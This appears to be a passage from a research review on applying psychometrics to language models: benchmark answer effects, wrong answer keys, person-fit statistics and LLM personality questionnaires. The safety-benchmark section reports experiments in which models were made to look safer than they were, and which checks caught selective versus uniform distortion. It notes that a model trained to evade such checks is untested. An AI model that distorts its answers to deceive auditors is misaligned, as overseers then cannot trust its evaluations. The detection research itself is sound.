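Two language models with nearly equal totals show how much answer effects can alter a ranking. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. In the version with 41 answer effects, Luo and colleagues calculated every language model's score with and without its average answer effect. Leaving the effect out lowered Phi's score by 0.838 logits and raised DeepSeek's by 1.302. Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. Half of all the language models moved at least 61 places.

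The 717 places depend on how the statistical model weights the 41 answers, so they do not measure how biased the original ranking was. Each system's effects must add up to zero over the 41 answers, however many items share each answer. If every answer were correct equally often, the average effect would be zero for every system and no rank would move. But 17 of the 41 answers are numbers that occur only in one counting task with 250 items. DeepSeek got 61% of that task right and Phi 39%. DeepSeek's average answer effect was positive in the counting task and negative in each of the other 23 tasks, so leaving the effects out gives those 250 items far more influence than their number justifies. In the version with 123 effects, where the numbers make up a smaller share of the categories, the two systems are 386 places apart.

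An auditor who adds a response bias or desirability term to a statistical model of self-reports would face the same kind of choice. The remaining trait scores depend on how the auditor defines zero bias, and the data do not determine that definition.

### Scoring the label or the text

The clusters might also depend on how an evaluator reads the answers. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can compare the probabilities that a language model assigns to the option labels, such as "(A)" and "(B)", or to the full text of each option. Luo and colleagues compared these methods on 18 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3, Falcon3 and SmolLM2 families, using 2,399 items from BIG-Bench Hard and three other benchmarks.

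With the same prompt, scoring labels instead of text raised the alignment between neighbouring items and their correct answers by 0.091 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.134). Without the weakest language model, the increase was 0.063. Printing the labels but still scoring the text made little difference (an estimated change of about −0.02). Some of the structure on the map therefore came from the evaluator's method. The comparison is imperfect because the text method adds up the log probabilities of all the words in an option, which puts long options at a disadvantage.

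This clustering did not mean that the language models were mainly choosing by label. When Luo and colleagues gave the options new labels but kept their wording and order, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label 19% of the time. Because each option kept both its wording and its position, the 57% could reflect either one.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a statistical adjustment to label scoring could replace a change of method. They included label effects when analysing the label-scoring results, excluded those effects from the scores, and compared the new ranking with the one from scoring text without labels. The adjustment made the two rankings agree less. For 17 language models, their correlation fell from 0.980 to 0.882, and the average difference between a model's two ranks grew from 0.6 to 1.8 places. With all 18 systems, the correlation fell from 0.984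 to 0.901.

The text-scored ranking is a reference, not the true order of ability, and the two rankings were so similar at the start that there was little room for improvement. Still, the adjustment probably removed some real differences in performance, because removing only a tendency towards certain labels should not have moved the ranking so far from the reference. Where an auditor can change the response format, doing so is safer than asking about labelled options and subtracting an estimated bias later.

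### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, which item response theory can help find. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 language models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On a sound item, stronger language models match the key more often than weaker ones, but they match it less often if the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once assuming that an extremely able language model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better.

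Among the 200 most strongly flagged items, 95% of those with a clear answer had a wrong key. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the other items. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements by weighing the verdicts of several strong language models, so the check is not fully independent of the answers used to flag the items. However, the ranking of suspicious items hardly changed when Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the respondents.

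For the 100 most suspicious items, precision fell from 98% with all 114 language models as respondents to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Many self-report studies have about as many respondents as the smaller panels.

Land and Bikel also found one anomalous respondent, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a language model trained to score other systems' replies. It agreed with the flagged keys on 78% of the relevant items, compared with 38% for similar systems. It might have seen the wrong labels in training, or its developers might have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel concluded that the answers alone could not distinguish these explanations. Strong language models also sometimes make the same plausible mistake on an item, and the method cannot distinguish this from a wrong key.

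### Measuring how unusual one pattern is

A person-fit statistic summarises how unusual one respondent's answers are, given the fitted statistical model. The best-known one, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern of answers:

$$l=\sum_i\left[x_i\ln P_i+(1-x_i)\ln(1-P_i)\right]$$

Here x_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P_i is the probability of success that the statistical model gives for a respondent with this θ. The statistic compares *l* with the value expected from such a respondent and divides by the standard deviation:

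$$l_z=\frac{l-E(l)}{SD(l)}$$

Suppose a respondent's probabilities of success on five items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected log-likelihood is the sum of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) over the items, which is −2.344. The variance is the sum of P(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]², which is 1.484, so the standard deviation is 1.218. The table compares two respondents who each get three items right.

| Items passed | Probability of the pattern | *l* | l_z |
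|---|---|---|---|
| The three easiest | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.2592 | −1.350 | +0.8 |
| The three hardest | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | −8.517 | −5.1 |

The two patterns have the same total, but the second is 1,296 times less probable. A student who copied the answers to the hard questions or misread the easy ones might produce it. The middle item does not affect the comparison, because the student is equally likely to get it right or wrong.

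If θ is known, l_z has roughly a standard normal distribution on a long test, so only 5% of ordinary respondents should have a value below −1.645. In practice, analysts estimate θ from the same answers whose fit they are judging, which makes the fit look better than it is. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that the values then vary less than a standard normal distribution would, even on long tests, so the usual cutoff catches too few unusual respondents. Sinharay also gives a simpler derivation of l_z\*, a corrected version that accounts for estimating θ.

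The item parameters are a further problem because, as Braeken and van Laar (2025) point out in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, analysts usually estimate them from data that include the unusual respondents, so the distortion affects the standard used to detect it. Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents*, cite a simulation in which the proportion of careless respondents that l_z\* detected fell from 96% to 76% when their share of the sample rose from 10% to 30%. If developers have trained every language model in an audit to sound agreeable, the share of distorted patterns could be close to 100%.

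Low ability can also produce an unusual response pattern. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a person-fit statistic to language models' answers on medical benchmarks, separately for each topic. Nearly all values lay between −1.96 and +1.96 where ability was high, but they spread much more widely, mostly in the negative direction, where it was low. An auditor who treated every low value as a sign of strategic answering would therefore mostly flag the weakest systems.

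### Changes on some items and changes on all of them

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested person fit on language models whose behaviour they had altered. They had first collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. These models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. An answer counted as correct if the benchmark rewarded it, for example, a refusal of a harmful request.

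The eight benchmarks measured more than one safety trait. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the language models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores correlated between −0.77 and −0.67 with those on two benchmarks that reward refusal. It works like a set of reverse-keyed items, since a language model that refused everything would do well on the refusal benchmarks and badly on this one. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three benchmarks without reversing OR-Bench-Hard, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing it first raised the correlation to 0.96.

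The audit used 196 items from HarmBench, one of the refusal benchmarks. It calculated l_z for 171 language models behaving normally and set the cutoff at the 10th percentile, −0.87, accepting a false alarm rate of 10% among ordinary systems. Theory for a known θ predicts a standard normal distribution, whose 10th percentile is −1.28. The observed values were bunched closer to zero, which is the narrowing that Sinharay describes.

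Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then tested runs in which a language model's behaviour changed on some or all items. They call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance on a test, but in these runs the scores rose, so the models looked safer than they normally were. The experiment therefore closely resembles the case of a respondent that gives a flattering account of itself.

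| What changed | Flagged by l_z | Median rise in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on some items (two designs) | 28 of 31 runs and 29 of 30 runs | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Behaviour on every item | 11 of 31 runs | 1.69 |

Selective changes produced unusual patterns, and l_z detected 90% of them in one design and 97% in the other. Uniform changes moved θ much further, but l_z missed most of them, as one would expect, since an even shift looks like a different level of the trait. It detected 18–20% of uniform changes in two variants of the experiment and 70% in a third, probably because the shift in the third was less even.

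Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed a baseline to catch uniform changes, so they compared θ from a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same language model. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of the runs of every kind.

These rates are less impressive if distortion is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 language models change their behaviour selectively. At the same cutoff, l_z would flag between 45 and 49 of them, along with 95 of the 950 others, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false. A flag is a reason to look more closely, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say when discussing the choice of cutoff. They also note that a prompt made their systems behave differently. A language model that had learned in training to distort its answers might do so less obviously, and their experiments do not cover one trained to evade such checks.

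A baseline also needs repeated measurement. When answers to the same items were collected again, language models' results differed from their earlier ones on a median of 2.8% of items on a benchmark scored by a classifier, and 25% on one scored by similarity to reference answers. An auditor who compared only two collections on the second benchmark could easily have mistaken this noise for a change in behaviour.

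### From benchmarks to questionnaires

Answering "Yes" every time scored only 49% on Web of Lies, because "Yes" is wrong about half the time. Self-reports have no correct answers, so only reverse-keyed items can keep a response bias from distorting a questionnaire score.

Marking items after fitting the map still works without an answer key. An auditor can mark each self-report item by its keying, by the desirability of agreeing with it, or by the position of the most flattering option. The alignment formula then measures how strongly the items cluster by that property. If items that measure the same trait cluster by keying instead of grouping together after reverse-scoring, a tendency to agree is a likely cause.

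Person fit can be used with graded scales if the log-likelihood uses the probability of the option the respondent chose instead of the probability of success or failure. Felt, Castaneda and colleagues (2017) applied this version in *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* to 394 people treated for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, who had answered 12 five-point items about their quality of life. None stood out by total score, but 18 had person-fit values beyond ±2. A standard normal variable falls outside that range about 4.6% of the time, which is also about 18 in 394 people. The count alone is therefore no evidence that any of the patterns had a special cause, and Felt and colleagues treat the cutoff as a starting point for closer inspection.

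Language models may also answer too regularly. Suppose that on each of 12 items the five options have probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% for a given trait level. A respondent that always picks the 40% option gets an l_z of +3.1, because real respondents at that level would vary more. A language model set to return its most probable answer could easily behave this way. A check that flags only low values would rate it an excellent fit.

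*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found many overly regular answer patterns on two seven-item scales about computer and mobile-device skills. It used infit, a person-fit measure with an expected value of 1. Values below 0.70 mean that the answers vary less than the statistical model predicts. On the computer scale, 43% of the language-model records fell below 0.70, compared with 38% of the human ones. On the mobile-device scale, the figures were 53% and 37%. Because so many people also score below 0.70, excessive regularity on a scale this short cannot identify a language model or show that one is dishonest.

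The number of items limits every check of this kind. If a distortion affects the same share of items, the expected size of l_z grows with the square root of the test's length. A pattern that gives −3 on 196 items would give only about −0.7 on a ten-item personality scale. In the safety study, cutting the test to 100 items did not weaken detection, and l_z still caught 11 of 11 selective runs in one variant. Few personality scales are close to that long. Repeated runs can supply more answers, but they do not add new items that might reveal a selective respondent.

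The items also need to differ in easiness. If every statement had a 50% chance of agreement, all response patterns would be equally probable and l_z would be undefined, because its standard deviation would be zero. Benchmarks include items that nearly every system passes and others that nearly every system fails. A personality scale for language models would need some statements that even a mildly conscientious respondent endorses and some that only an extremely conscientious one does.

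There is no general cutoff to adopt. Chen and colleagues use −1.645 for l_z\*, while *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* treats values below −1.3 as a sign of unusual answering on a self-report scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues derived −0.87 from their own cohort, which is the soundest approach if there are enough ordinary respondents.

Item parameters may not carry over either, even between versions of the same test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to two translated benchmarks, using just over 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. On a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, agreement between the languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for which items were hardest but only 0.19 for which items discriminated best. Paraphrasing a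 questionnaire item is a smaller change than translating it, but a statement about character has no fixed solution to keep its meaning the same when the wording changes. An auditor who rewords a questionnaire should therefore estimate the parameters again before judging any respondent's fit.

Finding a baseline is even harder. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues knew how their language models behaved before the change because they had tested them on the same items. A language model's earlier self-reports don't provide an equally reliable baseline, since the same training may have shaped both the earlier and later answers.

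## Questionnaire surveys of many language models

Reverse-keyed items can show whether a respondent contradicts itself, even without an answer key or a trustworthy baseline. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used this check to test why questionnaire scores differ across 56 language models.

### Trait differences against response bias

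The sample contained 46 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok 4.2. Stronger systems have since succeeded the proprietary ones. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation at a temperature of zero. The main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO-300, which measures the Big Five personality traits with 300 items. An archive holds the answers of 20,993 people to the same questionnaire.

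The test starts from a simple equation for respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*:

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and k_j is again 1 or −1, depending on the item's keying. The trait θ_i is on the same 1–5 scale as the answers, b_i is the respondent's response bias, and ε is noise. A respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones. With a bias of 0.5, the averages become 4.5 and 2.5.

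More generally, a respondent's expected averages on the two kinds of item are:

$$E[\bar R_f]=\theta+b,\qquad E[\bar R_r]=2m-\theta+b$$

A higher trait level moves these averages in opposite directions, and a higher bias moves them in the same direction. Across a group of respondents, their covariance is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f,\bar R_r)=\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2$$

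If trait and bias are unrelated, and there are enough items for the noise to average out, each of the two averages has variance σ_θ² + σ_b². Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2},\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

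A correlation of −1 means that only the trait varies, 0 means that trait and bias vary equally, and +1 means that only bias varies. The sign of the covariance shows which of the two varies more, even if they are related, because the terms for their relationship cancel. The formula for the share, however, requires them to be unrelated.

For neuroticism, which has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, ρ was +0.68 in the language models and −0.82 in people. The bias shares were 0.84 for the models and 0.09 for people. The contrast was the same for the other traits.

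| Trait | 56 language models | 51 language models whose answers varied | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between language models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five systems, including Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 8B, showed pure response bias by giving the same number to all 300 items. Excluding them lowers the share for language models to about 78–87%. The sample of 56 leaves some uncertainty, but not enough to change the conclusion. For neuroticism, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.51 to 0.80, which corresponds to a bias share of 76% to 90%.

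Some language models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so the bias was not a general tendency to agree. It was not socially desirable responding either. This test also cannot detect an exaggeration that affects every item equally, because such an exaggeration becomes part of θ.

### Consistency that depends on the keying

Meyer and colleagues next asked whether the same bias could explain why language models often appear reliable. They added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, which 1,507 people had also completed. Some were questionnaires and others were choices between gambles. In a gambling task, an item is forward-keyed if the riskier option is labelled B and reverse-keyed if it is labelled A, so a preference for one label has the same effect as a habit of agreeing.

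Across all 29 instruments, the average correlation between language models' answers to different items, after reverse-scoring, fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and one gambling task had an alpha of −0.52.

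A calculation shows why pure bias produces this pattern. Suppose ten items reflect only response bias, and the raw answers to every pair of items correlate at 0.61. Reverse-scoring an item changes the sign of its correlations with the forward-keyed items. With two reverse-keyed items, 29 of the 45 pairs keep their correlation and 16 change to −0.61, so the average falls to 0.18. With five, 20 pairs are positive and 25 are negative, so the average is −0.07 and alpha is −1.7.

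People's answers also became somewhat less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.41), perhaps because reversed wording confuses some readers. But their answers to balanced instruments still correlated with one another, as they should if people differ in the trait being measured.

The pattern in the language models held when Meyer and colleagues administered the instruments to the open-weight systems in ten different ways. They showed or hid earlier items, read the chosen answer or the probabilities behind it, and reversed the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and it was much the same in the smaller and larger halves of the sample. Leaving out every reverse-keyed personality item with a negation, which language models sometimes mishandle, changed the forward–reverse correlations by at most 0.08.

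### Larger and proprietary systems

The correlation describes a whole group, so an auditor interested in one system needs estimates for that system. The same equation supplies them:

$$\hat\theta=m+\tfrac12(\bar R_f-\bar R_r),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12(\bar R_f+\bar R_r)-m$$

If a language model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, its estimated trait level is 3.6 and its estimated bias is 0.6. It would score as clearly neurotic on the forward-keyed items alone, but at the midpoint on the reverse-keyed items alone. The gap of 1.2 is twice the bias, so a researcher could shift the profile considerably just by choosing items.

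Among the open-weight language models, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the relationship was weak (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25) and not significant for any trait. The proprietary systems were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Their forward and reverse averages were still positively correlated across the ten systems, but more weakly. Meyer and colleagues treat this result as descriptive because ten respondents are too few for a separate test.

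The proprietary systems scored 0.23 and the open-weight ones 0.48 on an index of average bias across the personality and risk instruments that had both kinds of item. Individual systems ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. The average human profile scored 0.09, but this probably understates the bias of a typical person, because the profile pools many people whose biases towards high and low answers partly cancel. The comparisons with the median person are therefore fairer to the language models.

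### What a small trait variance leaves open

A bias share of 84% means that bias accounts for 84% of the differences between language models, not 84% of a model's answers. Those differences could be small because developers train their models towards the same character.

Suppose every system is agreeable, with trait levels averaging 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while response biases average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bias then accounts for 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 80%, of the variation between systems, close to the share Meyer and colleagues found for agreeableness. A typical system still averages 4.3 on forward-keyed items and 1.7 on reverse-keyed ones, and might do so every time it is tested. A questionnaire would be nearly useless for ranking these systems, but it would measure their shared agreeableness quite accurately.

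The survey contains some evidence against this explanation. Systems with a strong shared character should score well away from the midpoint of the trait scale, but the language models clustered near it on every trait. But most of them were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and some of these barely responded to the content of the items.

A shared character is more plausible for the commercial systems in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. This study gave seven questionnaires to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, five times each in Chinese and in English. Most described themselves as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, and rejected statements endorsing dominance or cruelty. But the nine models differed significantly on 19 of 20 dimensions. Repeated runs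 of the same model were more alike than runs of different models, enough that a model could be identified from its answers.

Repeatable and recognisable answers do not prove that a model has a trait, because a response bias can be just as repeatable. Meyer and colleagues found that a language model's bias had much the same direction and size across the scales of one inventory. To tell whether the nine systems share a trait or a response bias, a researcher would have to compare each system's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

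The nine systems could also decline to answer, and they gave no valid answer to 13.3% of items, even after retries. The rate was 24.9% for extraversion on the Big Five questionnaire but below 3.4% for dominance and cruelty. Meyer and colleagues instead required their language models to choose one of the listed options. A model with no sensible answer to "I like to go to parties" still has to choose one, and a default option is an obvious choice. Forced answers to inapplicable items might therefore account for some of the bias, though neither study tested this.

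Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too soon that language models lack dispositions. Many of the items presuppose a body or a social life, so the problem might be the questionnaires rather than the respondents. They studied only two domains and only language models that had already been trained to behave as assistants. Their equation leaves out differences in item difficulty and any preference for extreme or middle options, and they did not register hypotheses in advance. The evidence is strong that ordinary questionnaires compare these systems badly, but it does not settle whether any one of them has a stable character.

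### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Different questionnaires might pick up something in common besides response bias. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, mental health and well-being to 50 language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-Pro. They sent one item per request and did not specify who was supposed to be answering.

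The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score per language model, giving most weight to the items that best reflected the main pattern in answers to that questionnaire. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second captured 12.0%. If the scores had been unrelated, the first component would have captured only about 8% in a sample of 50 language models.

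Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 had a correlation with the component above 0.50, ignoring sign. The correlation was 0.95 for a questionnaire about empathy, 0.94 for one about mindfulness and 0.91 for one designed to detect socially desirable responding. If a system stood out on all three, an auditor might have measured the same habit three times. However, the 47.1% applies to these summary scores, and the individual answers also vary in ways the summaries leave out.

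To find out what the component represents, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the language models' answers. The students judged, among other things, how far each item concerned a person's inner life and how good agreeing with it would make someone look. For 289 of these items, the researchers could also correlate the models' answers with each model's position on the component. With the other ratings held constant, these correlations tended to be higher for items about inner life (standardised coefficient 0.23) and lower for socially desirable items (−0.41).

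Language models at one end of the component therefore tend to accept statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", while those at the other end tend to reject them and accept statements that make them look good. Plisiecki and colleagues call this the "Pinocchio dimension". They suggest that developers may train their systems both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human, but they note that systems from the same developer often lie far apart, which is hard to explain by a deliberate policy.

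A second line of evidence comes from asking the same systems to answer as a typical human. Their disagreement shrank especially on some items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, as one would expect if they had differed over whether to claim such experiences for themselves. A score that gave the most weight to items on which disagreement shrank correlated at 0.86 with the component. Some of that correlation is built in, because both measures use the same neutral answers.

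The six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' correlations with the component. The remaining 77.9% could reflect noise as well as other properties of the items. These percentages describe differences between items, so they do not measure how much claiming inner experience and seeking approval account for differences between language models.

Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a motivation questionnaire whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the study kept that numbering, a negative correlation on these items means that agreement rises with the component. Mixing items scored in opposite directions would weaken any link between the correlations and the items' content. The analysis also has no term for response bias. A habit of choosing high numbers would affect many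 questionnaires at once and might contribute to the 47.1%. It could not explain why the students' ratings predict which items correlate with the component, because it would affect items regardless of their content.

Language models differ systematically in how readily they claim experiences, which matters to anyone interested in AI welfare. Neither a claim nor a denial is evidence of whether a model has experiences.

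### Language models that answer for people

Much of the evidence on how language models complete questionnaires comes from studies in which the models play human respondents. Researchers hope to use these simulated respondents to test new questionnaires or train clinicians. Because people have answered the same items, researchers can check whether the models' answers are more orderly than human answers normally are.

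The most visible difference is that the models' answers vary less than people's. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 language models received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and completed 68 items about work on their behalf. Within one completed questionnaire, the answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the real employees. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 personas played by gpt-oss-120b, on 14 items about computer and mobile-device skills. People chose the lowest of four options in 21.5% of their answers about computers, compared with 0.2% for the personas. Among people over 60 with at most primary education, 86.3% chose the lowest option for every computer item, while no persona did.

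Missing information explains only part of this gap. Song and Hong added details about digital habits to some personas, including 25 who had not used the internet in the past month. For those 25, the language model gave the lowest option on 17% of the computer items and the second-lowest on 75%. Real people who reported the same chose the lowest option 78% of the time. The model apparently answered as if not having used the internet meant "not really able" instead of "not at all able".

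#### Why alpha hardly changes

The raw values of Cronbach's alpha look ordinary, although such uniform answers might be expected to inflate them. For the computer items, alpha was .944 for the personas and .965 for people. On an 18-item scale in the Lithuanian study, the language models' alphas differed from the human value of .92 by .02 to .08.

The reason is that alpha depends on a ratio. An equivalent way to write the formula from the first section is:

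$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

In the Korean data, the personas' item variances added up to 45% of the human figure, and the variance of their total score was 41% of the human figure. The ratio of summed item variances to total-score variance was therefore only slightly higher for the personas (about 0.190) than for humans (about 0.173), which explains why alpha was only slightly lower.

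The personas' alpha is still higher than it should be for such a uniform group. When Song and Hong simulated human respondents whose skills varied as little as the personas' did, alpha fell by about .055. The personas' alpha stayed close to the human value, which hid both the missing part of the population and the unusual consistency of the personas' answers.

#### Scales that run together

In language models' answers, scales meant to measure different traits also correlate too strongly. *Plausible but Not Valid* checked this with the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which divides the average correlation between items from two different scales by the average correlation between items within each scale. If items correlate at 0.50 within both scales and at 0.30 across them, the ratio is 0.60. If the correlation across them rises to 0.45, the ratio is 0.90, which is above the usual limit of 0.85,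 and there is little basis for treating the scales as measures of separate traits.

On average, the language models exceeded the limit for 67% of the pairs of scales, compared with 33% for people. Their answers about performance, engagement and attitudes all appeared to reflect a general impression of each employee as keen or unenthusiastic. As a result, the simulated data showed statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven causal paths where the human data showed none.

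#### Answers that fit too well

Item response models can measure excess order more directly. Song and Hong fixed the item parameters at their human values and calculated the personas' infit for each item, where values below 1 again mean less variation than expected. Infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 for 12 of the 14 items, while the human values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. The other two items, both about scanning for malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78, because the language model treated that task as much harder than people do.

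When the same 200 personas answered three times, their answers varied only about a third as much as the human-based model implies. The persona therefore predicted an answer better than a real person's skill level does.

*The Average Patient* (2026) examines whole patterns of answers. Its main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). One person can reach a total of 18 by rating all nine symptoms at 2, and another by rating six at 3 and three at 0. The study had 17 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer as people with a stated severity of depression. It compared each response with those of real people who had the same total, so differences in overall severity could not affect the result.

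The simulated patients usually resembled the first person. At total scores between 15 and 24, every language model reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of its responses, while at most 62% of real people reported all eight. Responses from two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same language model. Across all the questionnaires in the study, they differed 1.5 to 11 times as much.

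Person-fit statistics confirmed that these patterns were unusually regular. A Guttman error occurs when someone reports a rarer symptom more strongly than a more common one. All 17 language models made fewer of these errors than real people with the same total scores, and 16 had higher values of l_z. A check for only low l_z values would miss this regularity.

People who pretend to be ill do not produce the same uniformity, so imitating a patient does not by itself explain it. In a separate dataset, students told to fake an injury answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. For language models playing injured students, the ratio was at most 0.37.

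### Do the item networks match?

Simulated respondents could have the right averages and spread but the wrong relationships between items. *The Average Patient* tested this by subtracting from each PHQ-9 answer the average answer to that item among respondents with the same total score, then correlating the remainders. The resulting 36 correlations, one for each pair of items, are similar to the item networks in the third section but simpler.

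In samples of real people, the correlations between answers agreed with those in the full human dataset at between 0.53 and 0.77. For the language models, agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.61, and 16 of the 17 models fell below comparable human samples. For instance, among real people with equal total scores, those who slept badly were also slightly more likely to be tired (a correlation of 0.08), while the median correlation for the language models was −0.03. Adding random noise until the simulated patients were as varied as real ones did not restore the correlations, and it reduced agreement to between 0.01 and 0.12.

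Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared networks of Big Five items from digital twins and from people. A digital twin is a language model that is given information about a real person, such as earlier survey answers, and has to predict that person's other answers. The study examined whether the items formed the same groups for twins as for people, and then whether each item was linked to its group equally strongly in both.

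The items often formed groups similar to those in the human data. With Gemma 4 31B, they formed the five expected groups with every prompt, even one that described only the task. Qwen 3.5 Plus fully matched the human grouping in only one condition. The strengths of the links between items never matched those in the human network. More than half of the items differed significantly from the human network, and many had stronger links in the twins' networks.

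The result for Gemma is more informative for an audit. If the five groups appear without any information about a person, they must come from what the language model has learned about which statements go together. An item network with the standard five-group structure is therefore no evidence that the model has captured an individual, even when that individual is supposed to be the model itself.

### Why too much consistency is a warning sign

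People's questionnaire answers depend on more than the trait being measured. A person may sleep badly because of a new baby rather than depression, or may be organised at work and careless at home. Item response models treat such specific influences as random variation around the trait and assume a certain amount of it. When answers show much less variation than this, they probably all came from a single summary.

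In role-play, the persona serves as the summary of the patient, and *The Average Patient* calculates how little information it can contain. A choice among four severities carries at most 2 bits, enough to settle two yes/no questions. Simulated patients with the same severity can differ only through randomness in their individual answers, and there was little of that. On average, each PHQ-9 item contributed between 0.29 and 0.73 bits for the language models, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for people with the same totals. Adding detail to the personas helped only a little, because most of it did not affect the answers. When the study instead gave language models the symptom profiles of real people to express in interviews, between half and two-thirds of the variation returned.

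A self-report could be too orderly for a similar reason. A language model might have learned a short description of itself as helpful, calm and careful, and base every answer on it. It might also be matching its earlier answers in the same conversation, or recognising what each item measures. Experiments have tested this last possibility directly. Answers produced in any of these ways would not show how the model behaves when nobody is asking about its character.

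Unusually high consistency is a warning sign, but not a conclusive one. An artificial system does not get tired or have a difficult week, and its dispositions could in principle be more uniform than a person's. High consistency therefore gives an auditor reason to look for independent evidence, but not to raise the estimate of reliability.

### From playing a role to describing oneself

The two groups of studies have seemingly contradictory results because the variation among their respondents comes from different sources. Language models playing people answer too consistently, while the 56 language models in Meyer and colleagues' survey lost almost all consistency once the scales were balanced. When a researcher writes one persona for a keen employee and another for an unhappy one, the prompts contain a trait difference that the answers can follow. In the survey, nothing in the prompt distinguished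 one system from another, so any trait difference had to come from the systems themselves.

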